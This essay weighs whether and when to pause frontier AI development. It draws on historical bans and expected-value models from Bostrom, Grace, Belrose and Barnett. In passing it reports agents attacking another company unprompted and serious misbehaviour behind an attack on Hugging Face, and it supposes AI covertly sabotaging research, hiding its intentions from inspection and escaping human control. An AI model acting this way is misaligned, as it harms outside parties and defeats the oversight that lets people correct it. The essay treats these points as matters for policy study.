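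Dozens of countries banned human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The objection to cloning people is largely moral, so no experiment will settle it. Karpf writes in *the myth of technological inevitability* that the magazine WIRED spent the next five years telling readers to get used to cloning. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, no one has shown that they have cloned a person. But few people had much to gain from it. A fertility clinic might have found some customers, while a government that wanted to copy its best scientists would have had to wait decades for the copies to grow up. Barnett and colleagues therefore accept cloning as a real exception but think it tells us little about technologies that pay off quickly.

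Nuclear tests had obvious military value, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the most powerful bomb in history the following month, so the moratorium did not simply turn into a ban, as Barnett's division suggests. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could enforce it without inspectors because aircraft and ground stations can detect fallout from a test thousands of miles away. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

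The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, which were harder to detect, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out more than a thousand of them. They gave up the tests that spread fallout but kept most of the military benefit of testing. An AI agreement that limited large training runs but not research could likewise leave countries with most of the benefit of developing AI.

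The best example of people giving up a technology at the height of its use is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. World production was close to its peak when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They first agreed to halve production and later to end it, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every country eventually joined. When someone started making one of the banned chemicals again, scientists detected it in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after they published their findings.

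The companies that made CFCs had the most to gain from continuing, and they fought early restrictions. But DuPont, the largest, earned only a few per cent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements at higher prices. Stopping cost it little, and might even have helped it against competitors that had no replacement. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped building better models, they would have no replacement to sell, only their existing models.

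### Reactors and bombs

Nuclear power shows that a government can stop companies that want to continue. The United States approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, though it finished many that it had already approved and kept most of them running. This resembles a pause on AI that leaves existing systems in use. In other countries, public opposition drove the decision. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month halt that led to the closure of all its reactors by 2023. The German government paid the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

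Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that American safety oversight made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. He says such oversight lasts because people blame regulators who approve something that goes wrong, but rarely blame them for refusing something good. The halt in construction also reinforced itself. Reactors had been getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, but from about 1970 they became more expensive, and with few new plants nobody learned how to build them cheaply. Regulation wasn't the only cause, since weak demand for electricity and cheap gas also hurt the industry.

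AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that restricted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that cleaner air would have saved thousands of lives. Even the higher figure is only about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue run rate. The restraint is weakening as electricity becomes more valuable. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a Three Mile Island reactor that had closed five years earlier.

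Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which military value outweighed the reasons to give up a technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up building its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals can't be expected to find such a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

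In October 1949, an advisory committee led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended that the United States not develop the hydrogen bomb, which would be much more powerful than the atomic bomb. President Truman overruled it three months later, largely because he expected the Soviets to build one. Both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1955, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. The build-up strongly supports the objection, since the leaders understood the danger and experts were telling them to stop.

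Most other countries did stop, however. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Many of these governments could rely on an ally's bombs instead. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also let them use nuclear power in return for giving up weapons, as a speaker explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

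### Which cases are most like AI

| Technology | Value given up | Substitutes | Who had to stop | How easy cheating was to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Months of research; no products yet | Other experiments | Laboratories worldwide, mostly with public money | Hard |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Some research, little profit | Safer ways to study viruses | A few laboratories with US grants | Easy with grants, hard elsewhere |
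| Human cloning, since 1997 | Small and slow to arrive | Other fertility treatment | Any capable clinic or state | Hard before a birth |
| Atmospheric tests, since 1963 | Some military value | Underground tests | Three states at first | Easy |
| CFCs, since 1987 | Large sales, mostly replaced | New chemicals within a few years | A few dozen producers | Easy to notice, harder to trace |
| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Power companies within one country | Very easy |
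| Nuclear build-up, not stopped | Possibly national survival | None for the superpowers | Two superpowers | Easy for tests, hard for warheads |
| Human-level AI | Possibly trillions of dollars, plus military power | Existing AI and human workers | A few companies, at least two states | Easy for large data centres, hard for research |

Whether people had a substitute explains more of these results than how valuable the technology was. People gave up CFCs at the height of their use because they could keep their refrigerators, and the nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests because they could test underground. Human-level AI is an intermediate case, because existing systems are a good substitute only as long as no rival builds a better one.

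It also matters who would have received the value. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, far more than anything in the table except AI. But no company could charge the world for a cooler climate, so nobody who stood to make a fortune has lobbied for it. In the inequality for when an actor stops, P is the actor's own profit, which is close to zero here. Korzekwa thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

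Three past cases resemble an AI pause in different ways. The atmospheric test ban required a few rival powers to stop something visible, the CFC ban required both companies and governments to act, and voters and regulators overruled the nuclear power industry. Only the nuclear arms build-up had military value comparable to AI's. But nuclear weapons mainly endangered the other side, and each superpower felt safer having its own. An AI that escaped control would also threaten its makers, so a government that understood this would have a reason to stop that Truman did not have.

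None of these technologies combined great private profit with decisive military power, and none could help build its own successor. Maas adds that past projects were easier to abandon when they were far from completion and had nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas AI companies can sell every model. Training an AI would also probably become cheaper during a pause, while reactors became more expensive during theirs.

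Past halts could also tolerate some cheating. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them, as Heninger notes in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, but the ban still did some good. Korzekwa points out that the risk from most technologies grows with the amount people build, while a single powerful AI might endanger everyone. Suppose ten actors could build such a system and each, independently, had a 95 per cent chance of holding back for the whole pause. The chance that all ten would hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With three actors, it would be about 86 per cent. This is a reason to stop while few organisations can reach the frontier.

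Heninger thinks AI is easier to regulate than these differences suggest, partly because the hardware is easy to track and partly because research would slow down as money and talent moved to other industries. He also argues that innovation depends on clusters of skilled people and rarely moves abroad when one country stops it. This argument is weaker for AI, because some Chinese companies are already only months behind American ones.

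### What the record leaves out

Maas points out that people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Historians may never learn of other projects that governments dropped in secret, so restraint is probably more common than it seems.

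The other bias makes restraint look easier than it is. When people stop a technology early, nobody learns how valuable it could have become. If scientists had made the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing permanent, it would now look like a minor sacrifice, because nobody would have seen the drugs and the industry that gene splicing produced. Giving up human cloning may look like a small loss for the same reason. Such cases show that people can stop before a technology reaches its greatest value, which critics of waiting already believe, but they don't show whether people would stop later.

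The better evidence on whether societies give up valuable technologies comes from the few cases where the technology was already widely used or had proved its military value. AI already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year, so even a pause that began today would be more like the halts to CFCs and nuclear power than the one Berg and his colleagues requested before anyone had a product to sell.

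## Is it better to try for a pause now or at human level?

Even if Dickens is right that a pause would be harder to get at human level than today, that doesn't mean people should try for one now. A late pause might be so much more useful that a small chance of it is better than a larger chance of an early one. Some people think either pause would do harm.

In an invented example, campaigners can make only one attempt at a pause. They have a 5 per cent chance of winning an early pause, which would do 1 unit of good, or a 2 per cent chance of winning a late pause, which would do 4 units. On average, the early attempt achieves 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units and the late attempt achieves 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so they should wait, even though a late attempt is less than half as likely to succeed.

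Write c for the chance of success and B for the benefit. The late attempt is better if c(late) × B(late) is larger than c(early) × B(early), or, after dividing,

B(late) / B(early) > c(early) / c(late).

In the example, a late pause is worth four times as much as an early one, and it needs to be worth only 2.5 times as much to justify waiting. If the chance of achieving a late pause fell to 1 per cent, it would need to be worth five times as much, and the early attempt would be the better choice. Dickens's reasons concern only the chances of success, while Scott Alexander's surgical pause, timed to fall just before AI becomes dangerous, depends on how much more a late pause is worth.

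### What a late pause would buy

The most detailed case for a late pause is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He begins by noting that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. If the patient waits, surgeons may get better at the operation, but the patient may die first.

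Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch it at once or never, and x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people longer lives on average when

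(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Safety work reduces the risk while they wait, but they go on dying of other causes. Let h₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and h₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk starts at x₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate w, then after t years it is x(t) = x₀ × e^(−wt), and the average person can expect to live for

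(1 − e^(−h₀t)) / h₀ + e^(−h₀t) × (1 − x(t)) / h₁

more years. The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. This total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

x = (h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ + w),

or immediately if it is already lower. At that point, another year of safety work would save fewer years of life than people would lose by waiting. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, w is about 0.105 and people should launch at a risk of 19 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, they would reach that point after 9.4 years.

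These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different starting risks:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

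Delays are longest when risks are high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If it progresses quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely progresses, there is usually little point in waiting.

The results depend heavily on what people value. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

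Bostrom's argument for a late pause comes from a second model, in which the speed of safety work changes. Until AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the real system and get its help. Bostrom doesn't define AGI precisely, but it roughly corresponds to human-level AI here. In his main scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives and at 25 per cent a year for the following year, before progress slows again.

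By Bostrom's calculations, if AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 9.4 months for 20 per cent and 1.3 years for 50 per cent. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, then at a starting risk of 20 per cent they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

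On these assumptions, a pause of 1.3 years just after AGI arrives removes 48 per cent of the remaining risk. A pause of the same length before AGI removes about 6 per cent, at 5 per cent a year. The late pause removes more than seven times as much risk, so trying for the early one is better only if it is more than seven times as likely to succeed.

But Bostrom assumed these rates of progress, and nobody has measured them. The comparison also assumes that both pauses last equally long. If commercial and military pressure is weaker today, an early pause might last longer. A five-year early pause would remove 23 per cent of the risk, and the late pause would then remove only about twice as much.

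Bostrom's late pause is also more demanding than a halt that leaves existing systems on sale, because he would hold AGI itself back from full deployment. A company would have to keep its most valuable product from most of its customers, so Dickens's point about money applies even more strongly.

People who care about future generations would wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest. Bostrom left that question for later work, but he notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be right on this view. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Critics also object to how he treats people alive now. Few people would accept certain death for 30 per cent of people so that the rest could live for centuries, but because Bostrom adds up expected years of life, he counts this the same as a 30 per cent chance that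 everyone dies.

### When waiting would be a mistake

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has listed conditions under which the case for saving a pause until later would fail. One is that people could pause early without giving up much. That does seem true of a pause of a few weeks, judging by what companies did in 2026. But a pause of several years by one company or country would use up its whole lead, leaving none for a pause at human level. An international pause would not use up anyone's lead, since nobody would be catching up.

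Pausing now would also be better if AI becomes seriously dangerous before it speeds up research much, because anyone who waited for useful AI assistants would wait too long. Kwa thought current evidence mostly ruled this out. Someone replied that this was their best guess of what would happen, and that the harmlessness of today's models is no evidence about a model good enough to double the speed of safety research. Kwa answered that AI was getting better at programming and mathematics faster than its behaviour was getting worse or its skill at covert sabotage was growing. For AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of safety research, he said, both its misalignment and its ability to sabotage would have to jump suddenly. He admitted that researchers lack good tests of alignment, and said he would change his mind if models stopped getting better at judging which research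 is worth doing while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

Kwa wrote this before the incidents of 2026, which make the condition harder to rule out. That year, AI was helping Anthropic progress about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but AI became dangerous at about the same time as it became this helpful.

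Kwa's next condition is that people must do safety research themselves, because nobody can easily check whether an AI has done it well. This would remove much of the advantage of a late pause. Researchers would still have a more advanced system to study, but they would work at human speed while AI advanced capabilities faster. Bostrom's burst of progress after AGI arrives depends partly on this condition being false.

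The other two items on the list have less to do with timing. Kwa thinks he would be wrong if the heads of AI companies turned out to manage safety research well, which matters more for who should run a pause than for when it should start. He also mentions that an indefinite pause might be easy once everyone saw that AI was about to become dangerous. Nobody would then need to give up an early pause to preserve the chance of a late one, but there would also be less reason to pause early.

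### The case for starting at once

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace thinks a first pause would make a second much more likely. She questions the idea that society has a fixed amount of "pausing credit", enough for a few months, which a pause now would waste. Many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind inspectors, procedures and people with experience. She argues that if pausing AI is the most important thing anyone will ever do, people should have done it before the time when it matters.

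Grace also doubts that anyone could stop at exactly the right moment, since AI would keep improving while people arranged the pause. Commenters on her post disagreed about how long that would take. One thought the American government could order the main companies to stop almost overnight and settle the details later, and cited its recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Another expected years of persuasion and negotiation, followed by a treaty that would take effect two years after it was signed. If a proper pause takes four years to arrange and human-level AI is three years away, even people who want to pause at human level needed to start arranging it a year ago.

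*Stop AI now* adds the worry that company heads may not be able to stop at the critical moment, perhaps because a dangerous AI has already escaped human control.

Lifland would pause early and then negotiate with China. He doubts that safety researchers, even with AI's help, could learn to align superintelligence within a year or two. If he is right, a short pause at human level would end long before the work was finished, however productive each month was. His plan addresses Bostrom's argument only if the early pause leads to a deal. Otherwise, the leader may have used up time that it could have used to pause later, when pausing would have helped most.

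### Trying twice

Campaigners can try for a pause both now and at human level. If the two attempts in the first example don't affect each other and their benefits add up, trying both is worth 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, more than either alone. The case for waiting depends on the early attempt damaging the later one.

Suppose that a successful early pause would raise the chance of a later one from 2 to 10 per cent, as Grace might hope. The early attempt would still fail 19 times out of 20, so whether to try early depends mostly on the effects of a failed attempt.

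| Chance of a late pause after an early failure | Overall chance of a late pause | Value of trying both |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, because the failure ruins it | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 1%, because the failure halves it | 1.45% | 0.108 |
| 2%, because the failure changes nothing | 2.4% | 0.146 |
| 3%, because the failure prepares the ground | 3.35% | 0.184 |

Waiting for the late attempt is worth 0.08 units, from a 2 per cent chance of a pause worth 4 units. An early attempt is therefore a mistake only if failure would cut the later chance from 2 per cent to below about 0.26 per cent, a loss of about 87 per cent. If the late pause were worth 40 units instead, the early attempt would be a mistake if failure cut the later chance below about 1.45 per cent, a loss of just over a quarter.

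Bostrom warns that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore their next warning. The campaign could also provoke AI companies into uniting against it and sidelining safety researchers. In the one real example, the companies ignored the open letter of 2023, and nothing terrible happened in the following six months. Yet by September 2026 about half the public in six Western countries preferred a pause, and the leading companies had stopped some of their own work. Support for a pause might have grown faster without the letter, but the letter's failure didn't destroy it.

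An early pause could also backfire if people decided it had been pointless. One commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* drew a comparison with Covid. Governments learned a great deal from the pandemic, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and opponents have since had years to organise. Others replied that a halt to AI research would hardly disturb daily life, and that the next AI scare, like a deadlier virus, would probably frighten people more than the first. Another commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

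A badly designed pause is more likely to spoil later attempts than one that people can see working. This favours a modest first step with a clear purpose, such as the domestic rules that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with. A government that had already slowed development this way would know how to measure capability and whom to inspect when it wanted to stop it altogether.

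### Why some people would not pause at all

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that any pause governments were likely to adopt would increase the danger. She thinks safety researchers make progress by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have left them with GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already. She sees the years before GPT-3 (2020) as a natural experiment, because researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and produced theories that proved of little use.

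This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because researchers could now use a pause to study systems with real and dangerous faults. When OpenAI suspended training in September 2026, it used its existing agents to find flaws in its defences. But Belrose's argument still favours a late pause over an early one, for the same reason Bostrom's does.

She also distinguishes the pause that campaigners imagine from the one that politicians would produce. She expects that:

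- illegal laboratories would train models on chips in countries that had not paused;
- the researchers who cared least about safety would move to those countries, or work for them remotely;
- governments outside the agreement would invest more in AI to overtake the others;
- officials would have to approve safety research in case it also improved capabilities, which would slow it down;
- companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model;
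- the decision to end the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

Bostrom adds that a pause might exempt national security, moving AI work from companies into military programmes that are less open and more interested in destructive uses. He thinks a leading developer that voluntarily uses its lead to pause avoids many of these problems, because it needs no regulator and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban can last longer but brings more of these problems, and a worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

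How much these side effects count against a pause depends on the danger it would prevent. In a discussion of her argument, Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent. She thought a successful worldwide pause would bring a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny, because somebody would need enormous power to enforce it. By those estimates, a pause would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the technical risk. A critic replied that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship.

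Belrose's estimate of the technical risk is low partly because developers can inspect and adjust every connection inside a neural network, which nobody can do to a brain. She expected training to almost automatically remove any secret plan to harm people. The attack on Hugging Face showed that developers with full access to their models can still fail to prevent serious misbehaviour, though it didn't involve such a plan. Her estimate now looks too low, but her worries about enforcement may still be right.

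### The overhang

If companies stop training larger models while computing power keeps getting cheaper, they build up an unused reserve, called an overhang. When the pause ends, they can use the whole reserve at once, and AI might advance so suddenly that nobody has time to find and fix its faults. Bostrom and Belrose both fear that this would be more dangerous than steady progress.

Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After a pause of D years, it will have grown by a factor of

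2^(D / 2.5).

Without better training methods, the overhang would be only 3 per cent after six weeks, but 16-fold after ten years and 256-fold after twenty. Better training methods can make it grow much faster. If research continued during the pause and cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, the overhang would reach 16-fold in two years. A long pause that stopped this research would therefore be safer to end than one that only stopped large training runs.

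Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they released a ten-year backlog over five years, the computing power a company could use per dollar would grow about 2.3-fold each year, compared with the usual 1.3-fold. Belrose objects that this is still faster than normal, and that politicians are unlikely to follow a careful schedule. Her critics reply that no serious proposal would lift all the limits at once. The backlog might also be smaller than she expects, because chipmakers would sell fewer chips and have less reason to improve them if nobody could train better models.

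The overhang matters more for a pause at human level. Existing systems also benefit from cheaper computing power, which they can use to try many answers and check their work. Ten years into a pause, a company could run 16 times as many copies of a human-level AI for the same money. If the rules allowed those copies to do AI research, they could accumulate many better methods before anyone was allowed to use them.

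### A pause that never ends

Some critics are more worried that a pause would last too long. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe, because it might hide its intentions even from close inspection. If a law required proof, officials could refuse approval for decades. The overhang would give them another reason to refuse, and it would grow with every extension.

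Bostrom describes how the launch of superintelligence could be delayed endlessly even if everyone wanted it eventually. Governments could keep putting it off, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge might also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have less to lose from another delay than a dying patient would. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but not necessarily if one company or an international body controlled the decision.

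An endless pause would also be hard to enforce. Barnett reckoned that if a worldwide ban on making advanced chips raised their price elevenfold, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the increase in about a decade. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, they would cancel it in little more than two years. Governments would have to keep tightening the rules, and Barnett feared that this would end in a global police state. Belrose similarly objects that a worldwide pause would probably fail, and that a successful one would require too much control. These objections are consistent, but a pause can't both collapse and last forever, so adding together the full harm of each outcome would overstate the case against a pause.

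One remedy is to agree in advance on what would end the pause. Bostrom models a policy of repeated safety tests, in which people launch if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the scenario with AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In other scenarios they shorten the pause. He says tests are useful only if the people in charge follow the results.

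A late pause has an advantage, because researchers could test the system they were worried about. An early pause would have to end either without evidence from such tests or in stages, so that people could test slightly more capable models one at a time.
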